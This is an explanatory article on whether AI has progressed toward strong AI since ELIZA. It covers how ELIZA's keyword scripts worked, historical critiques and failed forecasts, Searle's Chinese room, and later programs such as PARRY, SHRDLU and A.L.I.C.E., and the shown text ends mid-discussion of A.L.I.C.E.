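# Has progress toward strong AI stalled since ELIZA? How to tell research advances from hype

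## What ELIZA did, and what "strong AI" means

ELIZA is a computer program that carries on a typed conversation in English. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s, and people usually consider it the first chatbot. Its best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, made it imitate a psychotherapist. When a user typed "my boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA replied YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. It produced the reply by looking for certain words and rearranging the sentence around them, without any information about boyfriends.

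People still cite ELIZA in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people. One common argument is that ELIZA, a short program, fooled people in 1966, and today's chatbots do the same on a larger scale. On this view, the field has made hardly any progress toward "strong AI", and each new wave of excitement is publicity. Judging that argument requires knowing what ELIZA did, what strong AI would be, and what would count as evidence of an advance.

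### Why Weizenbaum built it

Before he came to MIT, Weizenbaum worked at General Electric, where in 1962 he published "How to make a computer appear intelligent", a short article about a program that played the board game gomoku. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes the article's sardonic measure of success in AI, which is the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they take to catch on.

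Shrager argues that ELIZA grew out of the same interest, and that Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research into how people interpret what a machine types. The subtitle of *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) supports this reading, since it describes a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. The experiments he proposed in the paper support it too. In one, subjects would believe that a person was at the other typewriter, and the experimenter would gradually degrade the program's performance to find when they stopped believing this. Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, and in his later recollections he put more emphasis on the trick of getting plausible replies from simple rules. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA for research on two-person conversation, and teachers at MIT adapted it for tutoring.

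### How the program worked

ELIZA has two parts, a general program and a script. The script is a list of keywords with rules attached, and a user can replace it without changing the program. DOCTOR is one such script. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who have spent years in Weizenbaum's archive, found traces of several others, including one for mathematics tutoring and a parody of Richard Nixon.

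When a user enters a sentence, the program reads it from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary at the time of the 1966 paper held about 50. The program immediately swaps some words: "my" becomes "your", "me" becomes "you", and "you" becomes "I". Each keyword has a rank, and the highest-ranking one in the input determines the reply. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", so the program can ask whom in particular the user is thinking of. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" highly because he thought that people who talk in universals usually have someone specific in mind. The program only ever transforms a single phrase, because when it reaches a comma or full stop, it drops everything after the mark if it has already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it hasn't.

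Each keyword comes with decomposition patterns, which split the user's sentence into numbered parts. A 0 in a pattern stands for any number of words. The program tries the patterns in order until one fits, then fills in a reassembly template, a stock phrase in which a number marks where part of the sentence goes. Most patterns have several templates, and the program cycles through them to avoid repeating itself.

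Weizenbaum's own example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me". In his explanation the pattern (0 YOU 0 ME) splits it into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The template WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU then picks up the third part, giving WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU. The DOCTOR script that he printed with the paper takes a slightly different route, because there the pronoun swap comes before the matching:

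| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Typed sentence | It seems that you hate me |
| After the swaps | It seems that I hate you |
| First pattern that fits | (0 I 0 YOU) |
| Parts | 1 "It seems that", 2 "I", 3 "hate", 4 "you" |
| First template | WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU |
| Printed reply | WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU |

The template from his explanation is third in the script's list, so a user would see it the third time they typed a sentence of this form. The program never uses the meaning of "hate". If the user had typed an invented verb, the program would have repeated it in the same place.

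Often a sentence contains no keyword. The program then prints a stock remark, such as PLEASE GO ON, or something it has stored. Whenever "my" is the leading keyword, it stores a rearranged copy of the sentence. The 1966 paper mentions only "a certain counting mechanism" that controls when the copy comes out. Shrager (2021), in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, found the mechanism in the source code. A counter runs repeatedly from 1 to 4, and if it is at 4 when a sentence has no keyword, the program prints the oldest stored item. This queue and counter produced the most striking moment in Weizenbaum's sample conversation, one that looks like insight. The user types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here", a remark from near the start.

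### What the recovered code showed

Weizenbaum published the method and the DOCTOR script but never the program. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the consulting firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a version from the published description, and it spread through university computers over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed a version in the language BASIC, a couple of pages long, for home computer owners to type in. As a result, for decades most people who had used ELIZA had used a copy rather than Weizenbaum's original program.

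In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written the BASIC version, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original among Weizenbaum's papers. The main program is only about 230 lines long. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of around 2,600 lines, including supporting functions. The team typed in most of the code by hand, wrote replacements for some missing functions and ran the result on software that imitates Weizenbaum's machine, the IBM 7094. ELIZA held a conversation again on December 21, 2024. By the team's count, 96% of the running code is exactly as they found it.

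The printout is older than the version in the 1966 paper. It has no stack for keeping lower-ranked keywords in reserve, and no NEWKEY instruction for giving up on one keyword and trying the next. It also lacks PRE, which rewrites a phrase before passing it to another keyword's rules, and it cannot jump from a template to another keyword. Hay (2024) dates the code to March 1965 and notes that Weizenbaum had added NEWKEY and PRE by the time he submitted the paper that September. Comparing successive scripts, Hay sees ELIZA gradually getting better at concealing its lack of understanding, "almost as if it was built without a plan".

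Given the published script, the old code reproduced the famous conversation except at two points, both of which depend on the missing features. Running it also showed that it can crash when a user types a number, as in "you are 999 today", a fault that inspection would probably have missed. Reading the code revealed a complete teaching mode, in which a user types a plus sign and then adds or changes rules in mid-conversation. Berry and colleagues report that the code also cuts sentences at the word "but", as well as at commas and full stops, which the 1966 paper does not mention. This explains one of the smoother replies in the sample. The user begins "You are not very aggressive but" and goes on to suspect the program of wanting to hide this. The program replies WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE, using only the words before "but".

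Berry and colleagues conclude that ELIZA was more sophisticated than its reputation suggests. They are right about the engineering, but the recovered parts still work only on the form of words.

### Why a therapist, and how people reacted

A therapist who follows the psychologist Carl Rogers mostly reflects a patient's words back and invites the patient to say more. Weizenbaum chose this setting because it is one of the few kinds of conversation in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The program needs no store of facts because the patient supplies the missing knowledge.

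Users also had to cooperate. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) explained that they were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and never to step out of the role, and that the replies deteriorated quickly if they did. He added that the continuity readers sensed in his sample conversation was "entirely illusionary" because every reply except the last answered only the sentence just before it.

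Hand edits on the archived conversations suggest that Weizenbaum also polished the sample before publication. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares the published version with a printout from March 1965, in which some of the user's lines differ and her mother never comes up. The 2024 rerun produced nearly all of the machine's published lines from the same input, so few of those appear to have been changed.

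The best-known reaction came from Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program over a long period and knew it was a machine. When she asked to try it, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The anecdote doesn't support so strong a claim, since a person may want privacy for a diary without supposing that the diary understands. His 1966 remark that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human is more direct evidence, but he gave no numbers and described no procedure. Other people were not fooled. Jeff Barnett, a programmer who showed an early copy to two psychology professors, recalled that they laughed and said it was perfect for teaching students how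 not to do this kind of therapy.

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its words resemble those of someone who understands. Shrager points out that this doesn't take an abnormal lapse of judgment, because people constantly read meaning into what they hear and usually have good reason to. The effect makes a fluent reply weak evidence that a program understands, but it gives no reason to think that a program built differently doesn't understand.

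Weizenbaum's own conclusions hardened over time. In 1966 he worried that people were making more and more decisions based on computer output, and that an illusion of understanding might pass for sound judgment. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. He also proposed testing whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it is told, which is a stricter test than whether it can keep a conversation going. If a man says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, a listener should infer that he may be divorced or widowed. ELIZA could not do this because it discarded nearly everything users typed.

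By 1967 Weizenbaum thought ELIZA should reveal its misunderstandings instead of hiding them, and he had written a new version with that aim. A user gave it the area formulas for circles and spheres, told it that a ball had a radius of 10, and asked for the ball's area. It asked whether to treat the ball as a circle, then whether to treat it as a sphere. When the user said yes to the sphere, it printed 1256.6359. This version could remember facts and calculate with them, within a script of about a dozen keywords.

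The attention went to DOCTOR instead. The psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby proposed using conversation programs with real patients, which Weizenbaum thought would remain technically impossible for a very long time. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a set of University of St Andrews lecture notes on his 1976 book, lists the proposals for automated therapy among the reactions that shocked him, along with the belief that ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language.

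### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) for the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". According to the thesis, such a computer can "be literally said to understand and have other cognitive states" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). Searle argued against this thesis but accepted weak AI, the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind.

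The common meaning of "strong AI" has changed. Most people who use the phrase today mean a machine that can competently do most of the intellectual tasks that people do, including unfamiliar ones. Another name for this is artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

A machine that could do any office job as well as a person would have general ability, but it might have no mind and so not be strong AI in Searle's sense. In principle, a program could also have a very simple mind and fail every test set for it. Performance tests are therefore direct evidence of general ability but at best indirect evidence of a mind. ELIZA had neither general ability nor a mind. It could keep up one kind of conversation with a willing partner, and by Weizenbaum's own account it only maintained an illusion of understanding.

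### Terms, and three grades of evidence

Weizenbaum wrote DOCTOR's rules by hand. Present chatbots instead use a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on numbers adjusted during training. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a browser or code editor, rather than only answering. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems.

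Hype means claims about a system that go beyond the evidence available when people make them, even if the claims come true years later. A careful claim that later fails is an error rather than hype.

Evidence for an advance comes in three grades, and ELIZA has reached two. An announced result rests on the word of the people who produced it. Weizenbaum's sample conversation was an announced result in 1966, when readers had his description and script but no program to run. A checked result is one that others have confirmed by rerunning the code, repeating the experiment or verifying each step of a proof. The conversation became a checked result, with two exceptions, in December 2024, and the check also revealed the crash on numbers.

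The third grade is a system that works in ordinary use, for people who did not build it and on tasks nobody picked to suit it. DOCTOR never showed that it could do a therapist's work. ELIZA did very well at amusing visitors when Barnett and his colleagues used it for that during late nights at the laboratory, but popularity is not enough to earn this grade.

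## The arguments that AI has stood still

People who say that AI has stood still since ELIZA can mean four different things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

| Claim | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Trickery | Chatbots only manipulate the form of words, as ELIZA did | A program draws correct conclusions from what it is told, even in cases unlike its training text |
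| Narrow success | Skill at particular tasks brings general ability no closer | One system learns a wide range of unfamiliar tasks without being rebuilt for each |
| Old ideas | Gains come from faster hardware and more data | New methods beat old ones given the same hardware and data |
| Levelling off | Recent gains are getting smaller | Yearly gains hold steady or grow on a fixed measure that still has room at the top |

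The claims don't fit together especially well. For instance, if gains are levelling off, there must have been some gains. Critics have made each claim at some point since the 1960s, often with good reason, because the field's founders had promised a great deal.

### Promises that failed

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Two years before the deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared these forecasts with the record in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A leading researcher had praised another program for a geometry proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. That proof, which shows that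 an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, dates back to Pappus, around the year 300. A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Simon made an even better-known promise that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, dates it to 1960 and points out that the surrounding passage is more modest. Simon expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. He was wrong about what would be technically possible, but he wasn't predicting the end of human work. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, an article from about 2000, puts the deadline at 1985, five years later than Simon's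 own.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That prediction is safer to quote than the more extreme one attributed to him in a 1970 *Life* magazine article, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and Muehlhauser notes that the article misspells the name of the robot it is about, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and describes an imagined scene of the robot laying bridges over crevices on the moon when it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

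The founders were also more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years.

### Conversation as a trick

The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called ELIZA "the direct ancestor" of the internet chatbot. He wrote that most chatbots, like ELIZA, use canned scripts triggered by keywords, and he concluded that such programs "are not AI". That was a fair description of the scripted chatbots he had in mind. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column from about 2024 in Communications of the ACM, makes a related criticism of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. ChatGPT has no keyword script, but the column says it is "just faking it" when it appears to reason.

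The columnist tested this with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. A car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. After the player picks a door, the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, and ChatGPT explained this correctly. The columnist then changed a word or two at a time to make six versions in which switching doesn't help, and ChatGPT recommended switching in all six. In one, the host opens a door and reveals the car, and ChatGPT still advised the player to move to the other closed door.

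This is a good test because the changes are small enough to trip up a program that has memorized the puzzle but not one that follows the logic. The result is strong evidence that ChatGPT at the time was reciting a memorized answer. It doesn't show whether later models do the same, but anyone can test them with new variants. ChatGPT was still different from ELIZA, which could not have explained even the original puzzle because it had only its script and the user's words to work with. Chatbot contests are a weaker test because they mostly measure whether judges are fooled.

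### From narrow success to general ability

Dreyfus also argued that early successes need not mean progress toward the final goal. Two researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. In most of the areas he surveyed, he found dramatic results on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns. In translation, for example, researchers soon built a mechanical dictionary. Five US government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years, but programs still could not choose the right word from its context.

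The mistake Dreyfus described later became known as the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It means assuming that success with a simple system is the first step toward an intelligent one. He expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

Dreyfus also had a theory of why the early successes would not extend. One of Simon's studies records a chess player thinking aloud, who begins by noticing that an opposing rook is undefended. Dreyfus asked how the player noticed. A program would have to examine pieces and moves one after another, which he called "counting out", but a person seems to consider fewer than 100 positions before moving. He concluded that the player is dimly aware of the whole board and is drawn to the promising part before starting to calculate. On this theory, programs succeed only where counting out is enough.

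Chess turned out to be a bad example for Dreyfus. The program Mac Hack beat him in 1967, and thirty years later a machine beat the world champion by counting out moves on an enormous scale. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, objected in his 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. The objection is sound, and it also applies to the comparison with climbing a tree to reach the moon, because nobody in 1965 knew how far a given kind of program could go.

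Even so, Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus wrote that further advances would need "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. Taken literally, this rules out today's language models, which run on digital computers. But Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with explicit symbols and rules, as was usual at the time. If so, a neural network is closer to what he was asking for than to what he was criticizing.

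The applied mathematician James Lighthill made a similar case to the British government's research funders. His survey in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) was based on two months of reading and correspondence. McCarthy complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that it refers to many authors but to no specific papers. Lighthill found respectable work in automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He was much more critical of the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two, and he singled out the combinatorial explosion as a cause of disappointment across the field.

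If a program has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, it has *b* to the power *d* sequences to check, a growth known as the combinatorial explosion. With 30 choices and 10 steps, that is about 590 trillion sequences, and a machine checking a million a second would need almost 19 years. A machine a thousand times faster would finish in a week, but in the same 19 years it could look only two steps further ahead. This is why Lighthill wrote that the explosion rapidly cancels out any gain in computer power.

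Programs could avoid the explosion of possibilities by using human knowledge to discard most of them. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data because its designers had built in detailed knowledge of chemistry. Each such success depended on what people already knew about one subject, so it helped little with the next. This argument is stronger than the one about the tree because it explains why progress would be limited. It also implies that a program could overcome the limit by acquiring the knowledge for itself. In 1973 Lighthill could reasonably say that programs did this only for tiny problems, such as recognizing spoken digits. His report damaged academic confidence in AI in Britain for almost a decade.

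By then Minsky was beginning to agree with the critics. In Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense* he recalls that early programs could earn an A in first-year calculus at MIT, but that none of the thousands of specialized programs that existed by 1980 could do what a typical five-year-old does. He thought the field had been wrong to start with tasks that people find hard. In 2007 he told *Discover* magazine that no machine could answer questions about the simple stories in a first-grade reader. This complaint was useful because it was specific enough for anyone to check whether a later machine could do the task.

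More recent versions are blunter. Erik Larson, an AI entrepreneur and author, argued that narrow successes bring general intelligence "not one step closer", as Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* reported in 2020. François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, gave the idea a more testable form in 2019. He argued that skill at a task says little about a system's intelligence if it has had unlimited practice, and that intelligence should be judged by how efficiently the system picks up new skills. He devised ARC to measure this, using visual puzzles that each have their own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. Chollet's version would count a good score on unfamiliar puzzles as progress, while Larson's would not count any list of solved tasks.

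### Old ideas on faster machines

In the early 1980s companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem such as configuring a computer order. In a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank contended that these systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques, which cheaper computing had made practical. A 2017 article made a similar claim about its own decade. Its opening line, excerpted in CSUN's *Progress in AI seems like it's accelerating*, says that nearly every advance readers have heard of depends on a breakthrough "that's three decades old". The breakthrough was backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust each number in a neural network to reduce its errors.

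Minsky took the complaint furthest. In a speech reported by Techdirt's *Minsky Blasts Modern AI Research* (2003), he said researchers had done almost nothing of interest in years. *Wired* quoted him calling modern AI "brain dead", and he particularly disliked the work on autonomous robots. In the *Discover* interview he said the field had run out of "high-level thinkers", and dismissed neural networks and statistical methods as too simple to make much progress. He added that with five good programmers he could probably build his own design for a thinking machine in three to five years. Minsky was badly wrong about neural networks, which, trained by statistical methods, produced most of the advances of the following decade.

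Language models learn from text instead of following handwritten rules as ELIZA did, so the claim that there have been no new ideas since ELIZA is false. Dreyfus quotes two researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who thought the most important kind of learning was still untouched because no program could come up with its own features, the properties it uses to tell one image or sound from another. Neural networks now routinely learn their own features.

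The claim is harder to judge if it covers only the years since backpropagation. The *Communications of the ACM* column describes one newer idea, the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that underlies ChatGPT. Its main advantage was more effective training on many processors at once. Because the design made more hardware useful, the gain can't be neatly divided between the idea and the hardware. A fair comparison gives the old and new designs equal hardware and data. Lighthill's arithmetic also suggests that faster machines alone were not enough, because the combinatorial explosion limits how much they could have improved the programs of 1973.

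### Gains that shrink

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the rest would take between 180 and 380 years.

By 2017 Hanson had added 14 named experts, each speaking mostly about their own subfield. Most of the estimates fell between 5 and 10%. Claire Cardie put language processing at 20%, while Aaron Dollar put robotic grasping below 1%, though he saw acceleration. Boi Faltings said that his subfield, which finds solutions that satisfy a set of constraints, had passed human level twenty years earlier. Hanson asked people to judge each field as it had been conceived at the start of the period, so that nobody could later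 redefine it around whatever had worked.

That was a sensible precaution, but the poll is still weak evidence. Hanson asked people he happened to meet, and there is no unit for measuring distance to human ability. The long forecast also assumes a constant pace, which the later answers contradict. Those answers are the most informative part of the poll, but they aren't in the original post. Three of the four experts he added from July 2015 on said progress had sped up in the last few years.

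By 2020 others saw a plateau. The *Scientific American* column cites a report in *Science* that core progress had stalled in some areas, such as information retrieval and product recommendation, and a study that found no clear gain over ten years in algorithms for improving neural networks. But progress can stall in some areas while continuing rapidly in others, and the column was written two years before ChatGPT. According to the column, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI entrepreneur, thought the field had oversold self-driving cars, diagnostic programs and chatbots. He warned that if investors recognized this, a new "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest, might follow.

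In March 2022 Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Developers had found that larger networks trained on more text made steadily fewer errors in predicting text. Marcus argued that this was an observed trend rather than a law of nature, and that fewer prediction errors don't necessarily mean better comprehension. Both points are logically sound, but they don't settle whether the trend continued or whether comprehension improved with it. Investors remained interested, and according to the ACM column, OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4, reportedly cost more than $100 million to train.

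### Searle's Chinese room

None of the evidence so far bears on strong AI in Searle's sense, a program that really has a mind. In his 1980 argument against it, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters. The rulebook is so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands none of the conversation.

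The man does what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle argued that if following the program doesn't make the man understand Chinese, it doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either. More generally, he argued that programs operate on symbols purely by their form, that minds have thoughts that are about something, and that form alone is not enough to produce meaning. Searle aimed the argument at Schank's programs, which answered questions about short stories, but he wrote that it applied equally to ELIZA.

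The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room, rulebook included, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Others have proposed putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols connect to the world. Searle replied that the cameras would only send in more symbols. Other critics question the intuition itself. A rulebook that could handle any conversation would be unimaginably large, so a person's sense of what such a system would understand may be very unreliable.

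Searle's argument assumes that the room performs perfectly. A machine that gets better at conversation, mathematics or office work only becomes more like the room. Its performance, good or bad, therefore could not show Searle that it had a mind or that progress toward one had stalled. If he is right, programming alone has brought machines no closer to having a mind than they were in 1966, however fast research has moved. Searle regarded the brain as a machine, so he accepted that a machine could think, but he held that thinking depends on the brain's biology. He reasoned that a computer model of a mind need not think, just as a model of a storm doesn't get anything wet. Persuading him that a machine understood would have taken a theory of which physical processes produce understanding, and evidence that the machine had them.

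### The AI effect

Defenders of the field complain that a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at the Xerox PARC laboratory, described it as "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Mind Hacks' *Minsky slams modern AI* (2005) gives chess as the example. In the 1960s people said that computers would never beat humans at chess because the game required intelligence, but they changed their account of chess when computers began to win.

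The complaint is fair against critics who announce a test and then withdraw it, but AI researchers set the chess test themselves. According to a history of the period that Muehlhauser quotes, the young AI scientists were convinced that getting to the essence of great chess playing would mean getting to the core of human thought. Everyone later learned that a machine could play superb chess and be useless at everything else. Dropping chess as a measure of general ability corrected that mistake, so the AI effect is a poor answer to the claim that AI's successes are narrow, unless the critic had agreed beforehand that the task required general ability.

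The reply that critics keep moving the goalposts works somewhat better against the charge of trickery. A critic who says that a correct answer doesn't count because "it's only statistics" should explain what answer would count. If none would, the objection is really Searle's, that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and it has nothing to do with progress. But showing that critics moved the goalposts doesn't prove that a program understands, and many people haven't moved them, because they objected from the start to how ELIZA worked.

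The AI effect concerns whether people call a method's results intelligent, so it has no bearing on the claim that the ideas are old. But it can make progress look slower than it is. If people drop each problem from the list of things that require intelligence once machines solve it, the list will always consist of things machines can't do, and someone who checks it every ten years will see no progress. Machines passed human level in Faltings's subfield decades ago, for example, but hardly anyone now mentions it as an achievement of AI.

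### Who has changed their mind

Minsky's views changed the most of any on record. He had predicted success within a generation, but in 1982 he called AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. The *Scientific American* columnist also went from believer to doubter, and by 2020 he guessed, and hoped, that machines would never equal human intelligence.

Hubert Dreyfus's revision was narrower. In a later essay, he and Stuart Dreyfus distinguished two schools, one that built intelligence from logic and problem solving and another that simulated networks of neurons and relied on learning and statistics. His 1965 arguments had mostly been about the first school, so the distinction limited their scope.

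Chollet has changed his position in response to a result. In a June 2024 interview, he said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" because the industry had become absorbed in language models. That December, OpenAI's new model o3 did far better on ARC than earlier language models had, and Chollet called it an important advance in adapting to unfamiliar tasks. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted the 2024 remark in October 2026. Readers who see the quotation without its original date will think he is more critical than he is.

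## How conversation programs changed from scripts to trained models

The claim that chatbots are ELIZA on a larger scale is partly about how they work, and anyone can check that part by looking at how later programs produce their replies. For almost fifty years, most conversation programs did work much as ELIZA had. In the mid-2010s, researchers began to train neural networks on recorded conversations instead, using the same basic objective as today's language models.

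### PARRY, a script with moods

Kenneth Colby, the psychoanalyst who wanted to use conversation programs with patients, had known Weizenbaum since before ELIZA. Shrager points out that in 1963 Weizenbaum thanked Colby for advice on the programming tools he later used to write ELIZA. At Stanford, Colby made the computer play the patient instead. *Artificial Paranoia* (Colby, Weber and Hilf, 1971) describes a program, soon known as PARRY, that imitates a paranoid man in a psychiatric interview. The character is a 28-year-old post office clerk who has quarrelled with a bookmaker and thinks the Mafia is out to get him.

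The interviewer types questions and remarks. The program stores prepared replies, a map of topics that leads from horse racing to the Mafia, and three numbers between 0 and 20, for fear, anger and mistrust. A threat raises fear and an insult raises anger, by an amount that depends on how far the number is from its maximum:

new value = old value + rise × (20 − old value)

An insult with a rise of 0.3 raises anger from 0 to 6, but only from 10 to 13. After each exchange the program subtracts 1 from anger and 0.3 from fear, so an anger of 6 disappears after six harmless exchanges, while a fear of 6 takes twenty. Mistrust falls by only 0.05 an exchange, and after any fright it never returns to its starting level. Colby and colleagues admit they chose the numbers somewhat arbitrarily.

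The program uses these numbers to help select its reply. When fear is high, it answers a question by asking about the interviewer's motives, and in extreme cases it ends the interview. A compliment lowers fear and anger if mistrust is low, but raises anger if mistrust is high. The same sentence can therefore get different replies depending on how the interview has gone. This was new, as ELIZA varied its replies mainly by cycling through templates.

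PARRY handled language much as ELIZA did. It searched for keywords and had no parser, a component that works out the grammar of a sentence. *The Central Processes of the Model* (1974), a draft chapter about PARRY, explains that the program takes its replies from ordered lists of whole English sentences and deletes each one after using it. When a list runs out, the program asks to change the subject, and when it has no more ways of asking, it ends the conversation.

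PARRY's paranoid character makes these weaknesses less noticeable. If the program recognizes nothing in a question, it can produce the next line of its story, which the interviewer takes for an obsession. A paranoid listener also picks out alarming words and ignores their context, a habit that Colby and colleagues call "of obvious advantage to a program which relies on key-word understanding". In much the same way, the therapist role in Weizenbaum's ELIZA had made the program's ignorance look like professional reserve.

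### SHRDLU, which reasoned about toy blocks

At MIT, Terry Winograd took the opposite approach in his doctoral research. He argued in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding* (1971) that a computer needs knowledge of a subject before it can deal sensibly with language about it. In his pair of example sentences, city councilmen refuse some women a permit to demonstrate, either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second. The grammar is the same in both, so a program needs to know something about councilmen and revolutions to work out who "they" refers to.

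Winograd's program, SHRDLU, covered a subject small enough that he could supply all the knowledge himself. It controlled a simulated hand that moved toy blocks and pyramids around on a screen, and it had a vocabulary of about 200 words. When a user typed a sentence, the program looked up the words and worked out the grammar, using definitions of the words and procedures for proving things about the scene as it did so. Then it moved the blocks or typed an answer, usually within 5 to 20 seconds.

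The command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" shows why these parts had to work together. Grammatically, it can mean either that the pyramid should go onto a block that is already in the box, or that a pyramid already on a block should go into the box. SHRDLU checked the scene, found that only the first reading made sense, and carried it out.

SHRDLU could also draw conclusions. In the sample dialogue, the user says that the blue pyramid is nice, and that he likes blocks that aren't red but dislikes anything that supports a pyramid. When he asks whether he likes anything in the box, the program names the blue pyramid and the blue block. It had to infer that he liked the block. Later he uses the word "steeple", which the program doesn't recognize. He defines it as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid and asks for one, and the program works out how to build it.

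This meets, on a small scale, the standard Weizenbaum proposed in 1966, that a listener should draw valid conclusions from what it is told. So the claim that conversation programs only rearrange words was false by about 1970, at least for conversations about blocks.

SHRDLU's method was hard to extend. The program could not have handled the sentence about the councilmen unless somebody had first written down the relevant facts about politics, and every other subject would have needed its own facts. Even with blocks, SHRDLU could do less than the dialogue suggests. Winograd said in a 1991 interview that he had worked through the dialogue line by line. He said the program would probably answer a new question if it was close to one in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it usable by other people.

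### A.L.I.C.E. and its 41,000 patterns

Richard Wallace began A.L.I.C.E. in 1995, and more than 500 volunteers eventually contributed to it. In *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E.*, Wallace writes that the program's technology is based on ELIZA. He stresses that A.L.I.C.E. was much larger, with about 41,000 pairs of patterns and replies compared with about 200 in ELIZA.

The program compares the user's sentence with its patterns, in which an asterisk can stand for any words. Some patterns lead directly to a reply. Others turn the sentence into a simpler one and start the search again, so many phrasings can share one stored reply. For example, "Do you know who Socrates is?" fits the pattern DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS, which changes it to WHO IS SOCRATES, and a second pattern holds the answer. The program can also take its own last remark and the current topic into account, but Wallace thought most casual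 conversation needed no memory.

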